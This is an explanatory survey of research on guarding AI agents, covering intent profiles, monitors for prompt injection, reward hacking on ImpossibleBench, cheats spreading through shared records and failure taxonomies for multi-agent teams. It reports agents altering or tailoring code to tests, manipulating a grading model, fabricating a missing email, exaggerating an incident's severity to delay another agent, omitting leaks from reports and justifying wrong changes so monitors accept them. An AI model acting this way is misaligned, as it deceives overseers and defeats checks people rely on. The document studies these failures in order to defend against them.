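Zhu and Wang derive the agent's limits from the user's message. That works when an employee asks an agent for a report, but the kitchenware shop's agent takes requests from customers. If a customer asks for $1,900 back on a dented oven, a certificate that accurately represents the request would allow the full refund, and only the shop's own $50 limit would stop it.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) starts from the organisation instead. Its system, developed at Microsoft, combines the organisation's policies, the duties of the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of priority. A lower source can add detail that a higher one leaves unspecified, but it can't authorise what a higher one prohibits. For instance, if the shop's policy requires staff approval for refunds above $50, the developer may also require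 a photograph for smaller refunds but may not raise the limit to $100. The user's request has no authority, and the system judges it against these three sources.

A language model condenses the three sources into an *Intent Profile* with five parts: the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use and how, the data it may use, and what it must refuse or escalate. Other models then use the profile to judge requests and actions. For example, a request to analyse a malicious prompt is normal for a security agent but out of place for a travel agent.

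The researchers tested this on 887 synthetic requests to 35 agents. The model had to label each request as benign, out of scope, abusive (a deliberate attempt to put the agent to another use) or malicious. They measured its performance by F1 score, averaged over the four labels. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct with the share of requests belonging under the label that it found. The model scored 43% when given only the request and its context, 45% when also given the original policies and configuration, and 79% when given the profile instead. For out-of-scope requests, the profile raised the score from 8% to 76%.

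The profile contains only information from the original documents, so the gain suggests that organising the information helps a great deal. But MAI-Thinking-1, which extracted the profiles, was also used to filter the benchmark for requests that were clear enough to keep, so some of the gain may reflect that model's interpretation of the policies.

The results were closer in a test on about 10,500 recorded runs from AgentDojo, an independent benchmark. Monitors had to detect when an instruction hidden in a document or tool result had taken over the agent. With the profile, a randomly chosen successful attack got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other run 94.9% of the time. The figure was 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

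At the fixed threshold the researchers used, however, AlignmentCheck did better overall. The profile-based monitor detected 93.3% of successful attacks and AlignmentCheck 91.2%, but 24% of the profile-based monitor's alarms were false, against 4% of AlignmentCheck's. Across about 2,480 successful attacks, the profile-based monitor detected roughly 50 more but raised over 600 more false alarms. A different threshold might suit it better, and anyone deploying it would need to choose one using separate data.

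Copty and colleagues also used the profile to rewrite or block requests before the agent saw them. In simulated conversations, agents with this protection handled 85% of requests correctly on average across the four labels, compared with 78% for an existing filter and 69% with no protection. However, they fully served only 91% of benign requests, down from 97% with no protection. A language model makes the judgment in all of these tests, so the profile is better suited to informing a gate than to replacing an enforced limit.

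### Making the agent declare what it is doing

A certificate limits an agent before it acts, based on someone else's request, whereas in *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) the agent must state its own intentions. The harness refuses to run a shell command unless the model supplies one of seven intention types and a written reason of at least 20 characters. Three types are read-only: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are setting up, making a lasting change, reverting one and cleaning up.

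The harness compares the agent's files before and after each command. If the agent declares a read-only experiment but the command comments out a line in a test file, the harness records a contradiction, and the agent can't edit this record. In one mode, the harness also blocks a command before it runs if the agent calls it read-only but its text contains an operation that looks like a change.

The researchers tested the harness with two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on programming tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. The agent cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The records revealed the cheating in 44 of these runs (90%), in every case because the agent disclosed it in its stated reason. One agent wrote that it was inserting a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values" to pass the tests. The automatic comparison found a contradiction in only three runs,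 all among those 44.

The comparison found so little partly because agents usually edited code with separate file tools. The harness assigns a type to those edits automatically, so the agent makes no declaration that could be false. Requiring agents to declare the type of their file edits would help in some cases, but an agent that cheats but correctly labels the edit as a lasting change would still pass.

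Most of the benefit therefore came from agents writing openly about what they were doing and people reading it. These agents had little reason to hide anything, since the harness took no action on what it found. Agents might become less candid if developers trained them against such records. The file comparison also detects only local changes, and a request that deletes a database on another company's servers may leave every local file unchanged. The researchers cut off network access for this reason.

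### Harm through permitted actions

Even with a perfect set of permissions, an agent can cause harm using only actions it is allowed to take. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives several examples. A company caps each transaction at $1,000, and an agent makes a $5,000 payment as five transfers. An agent with permission to look up individual customers looks up 200 and compiles a database that nobody was allowed to export. Five agents each obey a limit of one message per customer per day, and a customer gets five messages in a day.

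Better rules can prevent many of these cases if the software keeps a running total. Forrester describes one approach that ties each payment to an invoice and allows only one payment per invoice, however the agent divides the sum. The per-customer limit that the kitchenware shop lacked would also need a running total.

Totals aren't enough when data changes form. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes violations visible in a single call from cumulative ones, which a gate can recognise only from earlier events. It proposes a tracker that records where each file came from. A new file inherits the origins of everything used to make it. If an agent copies customer records into a file called "notes" and tries to email it, the gate can still detect that the file contains customer data.

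*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such memory helps. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, performed a calendar task with a limit on how much information it could share in total. With no guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every individual step was permitted. A guard that checked whether each action fitted the declared purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that added up what the agent had already disclosed prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

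### A violation that no single run reveals

Pandey and colleagues also describe a violation that a gate cannot detect from a single run, however much of that run's history it keeps. A scheduling assistant may tell the user's coworkers when the user is free, but the reason the user is busy may not affect which slot it offers. Suppose it offers a slot at 10 when a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and a slot at 11 when the same period is a confidential job interview. Both slots are free and either offer is permitted. Only comparing the two cases reveals that the private reason influenced the choice.

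Formally, for any two runs *t* and *t′*,

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(*t*) is the request and the declared purpose, D(hi(*t*)) is the private information that the purpose allows the agent to use, and α(obs(*t*)) is what the agent discloses. A run compared with itself always satisfies this rule, so no single run violates it. A monitor that sees only one run at a time therefore cannot raise an alarm about this rule without risking a false one.

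A test of nine language models as judges illustrates this. When the judges saw one step at a time, eight of them never blocked the scheduling violation in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked it three times. When they saw both runs together, eight detected it every time and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials.

This shows what a gate can miss, but it is little evidence that the problem is common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 runs. Where the leak matters, the simplest remedy is to give the agent only the free and busy times, since reasons it never sees can't influence it. This is another reason to derive an agent's data access from its task, even when each action is harmless on its own.

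### A false statement within the agent's own authority

In a second environment, Kanchi tested whether enforcing each agent's assignment would prevent harm to others. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and they shared one slot for urgent work. An agent could delay the other by downgrading the other's incident, which was outside its assignment, or by exaggerating the severity of its own, which it was allowed to edit.

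With no defence, Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek in 24. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 of the Sonnet 4.5 runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs, although both agents had enough time to finish. A program that rejected any action on an incident not assigned to the caller prevented all the interference and missed deadlines. A model used as the gate in place of the program did almost as well, with one missed deadline.

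In that run, the agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident and took the shared slot. Neither defence could block this, because the agent was editing a record assigned to it. Kanchi concludes that "scope enforcement is not harm prevention". Enforcing the assignment was still clearly worthwhile, because agents exaggerated in only a handful of defended runs.

To stop this, a gate would need to get the incident's actual severity from a source other than the agent. The kitchenware shop has the same problem if its agent records "arrived damaged" for a customer who changed their mind. The refund is below $50, the order is the right one and every call is permitted. As with proposals for larger refunds, attaching the customer's original message would help if staff compare a sample of the messages with the reasons the agent recorded.

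## When the tests contradict the specification: ImpossibleBench

An agent that records "arrived damaged" for a customer who changed their mind passes the shop's check but defeats its purpose. Coding agents can do something similar whenever they can see the tests their code has to pass. Jitskit's agents passed every test with a database that stored nothing, but nobody had written a rule against that. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines a case where agents have less excuse, because the written task is clear and a test contradicts it.

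### Building an impossible task

ImpossibleBench builds on SWE-bench, whose tasks are real bugs, and LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. In the *one-off* version, it changed a single expected answer, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 for some input must return 3 to pass. In the *conflicting* version, it kept the original test and added a second one that expects a different answer for the same input.

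For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the known fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they couldn't check its problems this way. They kept 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench problems, each in both versions.

In an ordinary benchmark, most programs that meet the written requirements *R* also pass the evaluator *E*, so a pass doesn't reveal which of the two the agent was working towards. The altered tests leave no overlap:

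{P : P satisfies R} ∩ {P : E(P, R, M) = pass} = ∅.

Any program that passes the tests must violate the written task, so the share of impossible tasks an agent passes is its *cheating rate*. The ideal rate is zero. As with reward hacking in general, "cheating" doesn't imply an intent to deceive.

### How often the models cheated

In the main experiment, agents could read and edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times, and after each attempt they learned which tests had failed. Their instructions prohibited editing the tests and required them to stop if they found a flawed one.

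On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The average across all models was 38%. GPT-4.1 produced only 13 examples of cheating across two versions of the agent software, or about 2% of runs. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These rates depend heavily on the setting. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The SWE-bench agents worked in large projects with a full set of tools, and Zhong and colleagues found that more elaborate agent software usually increased cheating.

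Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, which counts against the idea that they cheat because the programming is too hard. An agent may use up its turns trying to understand the code behind a difficult bug, but if it solves the bug quickly, it has time left to deal with the test that still fails.

### Stricter wording

ImpossibleBench compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. All four prohibited modifying the tests. The loosest also asked for code that followed the specification and passed every test, which was impossible. The second left out the request to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either prompt, so they evidently treated passing as the goal even without being told to.

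The third prompt asked the agent to point out flawed tests and to put a correct implementation ahead of passing them. The strictest prompt told it to stop at a flawed test, explain the problem and not tailor the code to pass it. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, while o3's fell only to 33%. Success rates on the original problems did not differ significantly among the four prompts.

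The strict prompt helped much less on SWE-bench, where it reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% with a looser prompt to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A team that had tested its wording only on short problems would have badly overestimated how much cheating it prevented.

The rule against modifying tests has the same weakness as PocketOS's rule about git commands. It forbids one way of causing the problem but not the others. OpenAI's models cheated in several ways on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and many of their solutions did not modify the test files.

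### Hidden and read-only tests

Hiding the tests reduced cheating on SWE-bench to almost zero for every model, because an agent can't fit its code to a test it has never seen. But success on the original tasks also fell. Tests often contain details missing from the written description, such as the exact wording of an error message, and even an honest agent needs them.

Making the tests read-only stopped the agent from editing them and restored honest performance. This worked particularly well for Opus 4.1, since the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating on the conflicting tasks by editing tests. It helped less with models that mostly cheated in other ways.

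### A way to give up

The strict prompt told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the software around them required a fixed number of turns and responded to every failed submission with more feedback. An agent that stopped and explained the conflict, as instructed, then received another report of failed tests.

The researchers next gave agents a phrase that would immediately end the run and request human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's fell much less, for unclear reasons. Success on the original tasks dropped slightly. In Anthropic's replays of a broken security exercise, permission to end the task also prevented most workarounds if the model received it early enough.

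| Change | Effect on cheating | Cost to honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt, short problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, and o3 from above 85% to 33% | No significant cost |
| Strict prompt, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | No cost reported |
| Hidden tests, SWE-bench | Almost zero for every model | Lower success |
| Read-only tests, SWE-bench | Large reduction for Opus 4.1, less for models that rarely edit tests | Little or none |
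| A way to give up, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1 much less | Slightly lower success |

Read-only tests and a way to give up suit different models, and a team can use both. Together they would probably have smaller drawbacks than hiding the tests.

### How a gate becomes a target

An agent that can see a gate and retry after each failure can use each result to guide its next attempt. This feedback helps with honest work as well as cheating. Allowing several submissions raised average success on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the tasks whose tests contradict the specification from 33% to 38%.

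Whether retries are worthwhile depends on how many tests are faulty. If 5 tasks in every 100 had a contradictory test, retries would add about 2.85 successes on the other 95 tasks and 0.25 false acceptances on those five, or roughly eleven successes for each false acceptance. That ratio would be fine for a marketing page but poor for code that calculates refunds. The true ratio is somewhat lower, because agents occasionally cheat on ordinary tasks too, and some of the added successes would come from cheating.

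Limiting submissions made only a modest difference, probably because the agents could run the visible tests themselves. Even an agent allowed one submission could have revised its code against those tests many times before submitting.

Telling agents about the acceptance check can be enough to make them target it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems from the LiveCodeBench part of the benchmark. Every agent's instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and allowed it to abort with an explanation. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams that didn't receive the sentence, and had no earlier work to look at, cheated in 4 of 68.

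The sentence was true, and many teams would include a similar one to be helpful. It gave agents a second definition of success that conflicted with the first, although it didn't permit cheating.

An agent can also try to manipulate a language model that checks its work. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an earlier version of the model whose coding work needed approval from a language-model judge. After the judge rejected its work several times, partly because of a fault in the surrounding software, the model added text intended to manipulate the judge. Anthropic found fewer than ten such cases and thinks the attempt would have fooled very few models.

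### Saying which source wins

Suppose the kitchenware shop asks a coding agent to update its refund software. The specification now allows damage claims for 45 days after delivery, but an old test passes only if the program rejects a claim on day 40. The agent can't satisfy both, and it can't be sure which is out of date.

The specification should settle this in advance: "If a test contradicts this document, follow the document, leave the test failing and name it in your report." Where a wrong guess would have serious consequences, it should instead tell the agent to stop and ask, because the test may record something the document no longer contains, such as a decision by the shop's accountant.

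The shop's release process must also allow for this outcome. If it accepts code only when every test passes, it blocks work from agents that obey the rule and accepts it only from agents that break it. The process needs a third result, besides pass and fail, that sends the disputed test to someone who can correct it.

### Warnings in the 2026 system cards

Newer models cheat less on impossible tasks, though not reliably. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 impossible coding problems, with and without an instruction that discouraged cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card, Mythos Preview's cheating rate was 37.5% without the instruction and 20.0% with it, while Opus 4.6's was 45.0% and 37.5%. The instruction therefore reduced cheating more in the newer model.

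Anthropic also tested models on impossible tasks outside programming, in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. For instance, a user might ask it to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user, but it may write the missing email itself and send it. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview did something of this kind in 13.3% of tasks with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with a warning. Opus 4.6 had a higher rate with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), which could be chance or an error in reading the chart.

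In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on this kind of computer task, whatever the prompt, though it still did better with a warning than without one.

Warnings can also make an agent less open about what it did. In another test from the June system card, models working on Anthropic's own systems could come across leaked answers. When the prompt described using leaked information as "cheating", all the Claude models were less likely to mention the leak in their final explanations. The figures cover every run in which a model saw the leak, so they may include runs in which it didn't use the answers. Anthropic still interprets the result as reduced honesty. Asking models to report leaks worked better, but Mythos 5 still failed to do so in around 25% of runs.

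This is a reason to write the instruction as a request for information. If the instruction is "If a test looks wrong, name it and explain why", an agent can give the shop useful information without describing its own conduct as misbehaviour. Anthropic used similar wording in a broader set of coding tests: "If anything is unclear, ambiguous, or seems wrong, stop and ask me".

### After a gate rejects the cheat

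Vaid's experiments show that rejecting bad work at a gate does not stop the damage from spreading when other agents can read the rejected work. The experiments involved 20,111 agents from six commercial models, about four fifths of them gpt-5.6-luna. Many of the agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions.

When gpt-5.6-luna agents were shown a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those shown only honest work. Vaid then kept the code the same and changed the label. In one experiment, 96% copied the cheat when it was marked as accepted, and 68% did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected from the start.

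In a further experiment, a language model reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The experiment doesn't seem to have included agents that saw no cheat, so it's unclear how many of the 59 cheated because of what they saw. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, which suggests that most of them did.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and several agents cited it in their written reasoning. The record also supplies a working method, since every honest solution in it has failed the faulty test and the cheat has passed. The second explanation seems to account for much of the copying in teams, because removing the labels from an accepted record only reduced copying from 81 to 74 of 84 agents. Rejecting the cheat withdraws the permission but leaves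 the method in the record for other agents to find.

Vaid suggests removing rejected work from the shared record, but didn't test this remedy. A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early enough. When a teammate posted in the team's chat that the test was faulty and the rule still applied, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. If the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A similar note made almost no difference when it was placed in the record, above an honest agent's code, instead of in the chat.

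Starting a new session also limited the effect. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating on the first problem spread to 30% of agents within three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

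Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so agents that see each other's work don't inevitably copy cheats. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good record in one experiment is a weak reason to leave rejected code where agents can see it.

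Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Agents could not tailor their code to tests they cannot see, but hidden tests may not detect much cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally on another set of LiveCodeBench problems, while a language-model judge did very well in clear cases. One possible reason is that a program can give a wrong answer just for the case in a faulty test and be correct everywhere else. A hidden test would catch this only if it covered the same case and expected the right answer.

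Language-model monitors have more difficulty detecting cheating in larger projects. Those tested by Zhong and colleagues detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Some agents had given plausible reasons for their changes. In one case, Opus 4.1 justified the wrong behaviour as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

### Are broken tests like ordinary work?

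In the one-off version under a loose prompt, an agent may reasonably conclude that a test contradicting the task reflects what the user wants, because no sensible developer would write such a test on purpose and working tests are often more up to date than documents. This reasoning is weaker when the instructions tell the agent to stop at a flawed test. It is weaker still in the conflicting version, where two tests expect different answers to the same question and no reading of the user's wishes reconciles them.

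Agents also exploit tests that nobody has deliberately broken. Zhong and colleagues read some of the successful runs that their monitors had flagged on the unaltered benchmarks, and found that most did involve cheating. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that on ordinary tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. Looking up a fix may break no rule, and an employer might welcome it. NIST, the US standards agency, counts it as cheating in an evaluation if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, even if the prompt didn't prohibit it. Jain's figure is therefore good evidence that agents take whatever route passes the tests, but not that they disobey instructions.

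The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a closer parallel. The agents were working on mathematical proofs, and one discovered a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. As in Vaid's experiments, the cheat spread because the checker accepted it, but here the flaw was accidental and an agent found it without help.

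The objection does hold against using the benchmark's rates as forecasts. They measure how often an agent cheats when a test contradicts the specification, but the number of false acceptances also depends on how often such conflicts arise. If one task in fifty has a contradictory test and the agent cheats on half of those, one task in a hundred will end in a false acceptance. Few teams know how many of their tests are wrong. They are more likely to find out from an agent that reports conflicts, since one that cheats leaves the faulty test in place and passing.

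## Where defects enter and where gates catch them: multi-agent software teams

Broken tests are only one source of false acceptances. A defect can enter when someone writes the task, when an agent plans the work or when one agent passes a result to another, and it survives if whoever checks the result looks for the wrong thing. These stages are easier to tell apart in multi-agent software teams because the agents hand work over in writing. Typically, one agent acts as product manager, another as programmer and a third as tester.

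### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of seven such systems. Expert annotators read about 150 transcripts and built their categories from what they found. Three of them then labelled the same transcripts separately, compared their answers and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then applied the finished definitions to more than 1,600 transcripts. When tested against the experts' labels, the model was 94% accurate, with a kappa of 0.77.

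The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several.

| Group | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design, including the specification | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
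| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The first group, which an earlier version of the paper called "specification issues", accounts for over 40% of failures, but the detailed figures don't show that poor instructions caused them all. An agent that disobeys its specification may well have had a good one, and an agent that repeats a step may have lost track of its work. Better-written instructions are the most obvious remedy when agents don't know when to stop or fail to ask a question they should have asked. Those two kinds of failure make up 19.2% of the total.

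The share for verification also doesn't measure how many defects better gates could have caught. In one case, a team wrote a chess program, and its reviewers checked that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess. One mistake introduced the defect and another let it through. A better check could have caught the defect whichever group the first mistake belonged to.

### Better role descriptions against an added check

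Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev, a system that simulates a small software company. The original version solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). They first rewrote the role descriptions so that, for example, only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. This version solved 11 tasks (34.4%). In a separate change, they added a review loop that kept the agents working until the one playing the chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment. That version solved 13 tasks (40.6%).

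The added check did better than the improved descriptions by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The version with the added check still failed on 19 of the 32 tasks.

The order was different on mathematics problems. With a system called AG2 running on GPT-4, a rewritten prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new team structure with a dedicated verifier reached only 85.5%. The rewritten prompt also told the agents to verify their answers, so the test doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of checking. I wouldn't conclude from either test that one approach is generally better.

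These systems ran on models that are now old, but later work has found similar problems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same categories to failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model, and found that verification failures were still common on SWE-bench. The agents often ignored the stronger model's advice when they had not chosen when to consult it. The stronger model can catch mistakes, but consulting it adds a handover that can also fail.

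The categories don't cover every kind of team, either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of their failures fit no category in the original list, such as never discovering that another agent has an ability the task needs. An act that is loyal to one agent's employer can also count as a failure for another agent's employer.

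The labels depend on a language model that misses some failures. *MASIF* (2026) used one to look for less obvious failures in 1,828 transcripts, including 1,048 from Cemri and colleagues' collection. Two people audited a sample and found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of those 21 were found by both people, so human readers evidently miss many too.

### What bug reports record

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied bug reports and code fixes instead of transcripts. They collected 13,602 reports and fixes from 40 popular repositories of software for building or running agents, and sorted a sample of 385 faults into 34 types. The largest of their four broad groups, with 155 faults, covers infrastructure, such as installation, software versions and error handling. The reasoning and control group has 86 faults.

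The most common root cause (28.0%) is a *data schema mismatch*, in which one component produces data in a form that another can't use. In one case, a function returned nothing where the next component expected a pair of values, and the program crashed. The second most common is *dependency drift* (21.9%), in which outside software changes and the agent software isn't updated to match. For example, an update to OpenAI's client library removed support for the "request_timeout" setting, so requests from a widely used agent framework began to fail.

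A different prompt would have done little about either example. Dependency drift is a model gap that opens after release, when a true assumption about the environment becomes false. Teams can address it by pinning each library's version and rerunning the tests before changing it. A simple program that checks the format of each message can catch schema mismatches and reject bad data before it spreads. Such a check seems especially worthwhile for agents, because language models produce loosely structured text and most software requires exact structure. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors of this sort accounted for nearly 38% of task failures in production use of CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system.

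The two taxonomies look so different mainly because one draws on bug reports and the other on transcripts. A failed framework installation can lead to a bug report but produces no transcript, while an agent that builds the wrong program from a vague request produces a transcript but reveals no framework fault to report. Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners, and 83.8% of respondents said the taxonomy based on bug reports covered the faults they had met. Their suggested additions included coordination between agents and failures of meaning, where transcripts are more informative.

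Neither taxonomy measures how many defects arise because nobody wrote down a requirement. An annotator reading a transcript can see that an agent broke a rule, but can't easily tell that a rule was missing.

### A gate before any code exists

Specialist Orchestrated Queuing (SPOQ) adds an earlier check by scoring a written plan before any agent writes code (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026). The plan breaks a goal into small tasks, each with a description, a list of files to change and acceptance conditions. The system also scores the code afterwards. Claude Opus agents write the code, Claude Sonnet agents review it, and Claude Haiku agents investigate failed builds.

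The plan receives a score from 0 to 100 on each of ten criteria, such as whether the goal is clear, whether the tasks cover every success criterion and whether the plan deals with risks. If *M*ᵢ is the score on criterion *i*, the plan passes when

(M₁ + … + M₁₀) / 10 ≥ 95 and every Mᵢ ≥ 90.

The second condition prevents a plan with excellent diagrams but poor coverage from passing. A single badly specified task also makes the whole plan fail.

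In June 2026, Carbowitz and Kumar published a comparison of three ways of working on four software projects, including an online shop and a chat system. They ran Claude four times on each project for each way of working.

| Condition | Defects per task | Tests passed | Rounds of rework | Security issues identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation, with testing only at the end | 0.34 | 91.25% | 3.75 | 1.75 |
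| Checks on code only | 0.29 | 95.00% | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| Checks on plan and code | 0.20 | 99.75% | 1.00 | 4.75 |

Checking the code removed 0.05 defects per task, and also checking the plan removed another 0.09. A single run on each project with Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, put the conditions in the same order, with overall quality scores of 58, 70 and 83 out of 100.

The plan check may not account for all of the second improvement. The full version also divided the work into tasks with stated dependencies and ran independent ones in parallel. Its code may have been better because its agents worked from a better plan, even if the gate never rejected one. Testing either the structured plan with no gate or a plan check with no code check would have separated these effects.

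Carbowitz and Kumar also built the system they were testing, wrote the benchmark and chose the measures. They acknowledge that four projects is a modest number and that nobody has tested whether the model's quality scores are reliable. They interpret the security figures generously. When the number of security issues rises with more validation, they attribute the rise to better detection, but in their next experiment they attribute a fall to better security. Either explanation could be right, but the number of issues alone isn't enough to tell.

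The meaning of "per task" is also unclear. The runs differed by only about 0.03 defects per task, which is too little if each project counts as one task, because defects come in whole numbers. "Task" probably means one of the small jobs within a project, and the number of jobs per project may have varied between conditions.

The next experiment raises a larger doubt about the size of these effects. On the same four projects, SPOQ left 0.47 defects per task when it ran without human help. That is more than Claude left with no validation in the first experiment, and 0.27 more than SPOQ left there with both checks. The latter difference is almost twice the improvement credited to the checks. The ordering of the three conditions is plausible, but the sizes of the effects may not carry over to another team.

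### Why a plan check acts on the specification

A plan is an agent's output, so a check that accepts or rejects it is a validation gate. The plan is also the specification for the agents that write the code, so rejecting a vague task before it reaches them prevents any defects the vagueness would have caused.

Suppose the kitchenware shop asks a team of agents to add extended holiday returns to its refund software. The plan includes tasks for changing the deadline, updating the returns form and writing tests, but none for gifts, which the request mentioned. Someone who notices the gap in the plan can fix it by adding a line. If nobody notices until the code is finished, an agent has to change the database, the form and the tests, and other agents may already have built on all three.

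The gate can compare the plan only with what somebody has written. SPOQ calculates its coverage score as

coverage = 100 × (success criteria that have a task) / (all success criteria in the plan).

If the shop lists ten criteria and the plan has tasks for all ten, the score is 100. It is still 100 if the shop forgot an eleventh, such as sending the money to the person who paid rather than the person who received the gift. Other criteria cover risks and clarity and might prompt someone to notice the omission, but the score doesn't depend on whether anyone does.

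People can supply requirements that the plan lacks. When a person reviewed and refined SPOQ's plans, defects fell from 0.47 to 0.03 per task, though the agents went through 2.5 rounds of rework instead of one and changed far more lines of code. A similar test with Qwen compared only the plans. There, the reviewer added rules for replacing login tokens and for restricting users to their own data. Sion and April's language-model reviewers had missed a comparable question about administrators' access.

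AgentFixer applies the same idea to prompts. It has fifteen checks, most of which use a language model as judge. Four of them read only the system prompt, so a team can run them before its agent has done anything. These four look for contradictory instructions, examples that don't match the instructions, missing edge cases and examples that cover too few situations. Mulian and colleagues used the findings from all fifteen checks to rewrite prompts for CUGA, which kept its benchmark results and improved noticeably on mid-sized models.

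Checks of this kind can produce more warnings than anyone can read. Mulian and colleagues write that their tools may flag over 80% of model calls in complex workflows, and they built another tool to group and rank the warnings. Many of the flagged calls were probably harmless, since CUGA, running on GPT-4o, still solved 14 of 24 benchmark tasks.

### Counting the defects that escape

A calculation with invented numbers shows when it is better to improve the specification and when to add a gate. Suppose a project would produce 40 defects if nobody checked anything. Ten come from omissions that the gate shares, because whoever wrote the gate worked from the same incomplete requirements. The gate catches none of those and 80% of the other 30. If *N* is the total number of defects, *S* the number from shared omissions, *c* the share of the others that each gate catches and *k* the number of independent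 gates, the number that escape is

escaped = S + (N − S)(1 − c)ᵏ.

| What the team does | Shared omissions left | Other defects left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one gate | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Adds a second, independent gate | 10 | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| Adds a third | 10 | 0.24 | 10.24 |
| Keeps one gate and halves the omissions | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Halves the omissions and uses two gates | 5 | 1.2 | 6.2 |

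With one gate in place, halving the omissions lowers the total slightly more than adding a second gate does. No number of gates can bring the total below ten until somebody supplies a missing requirement.

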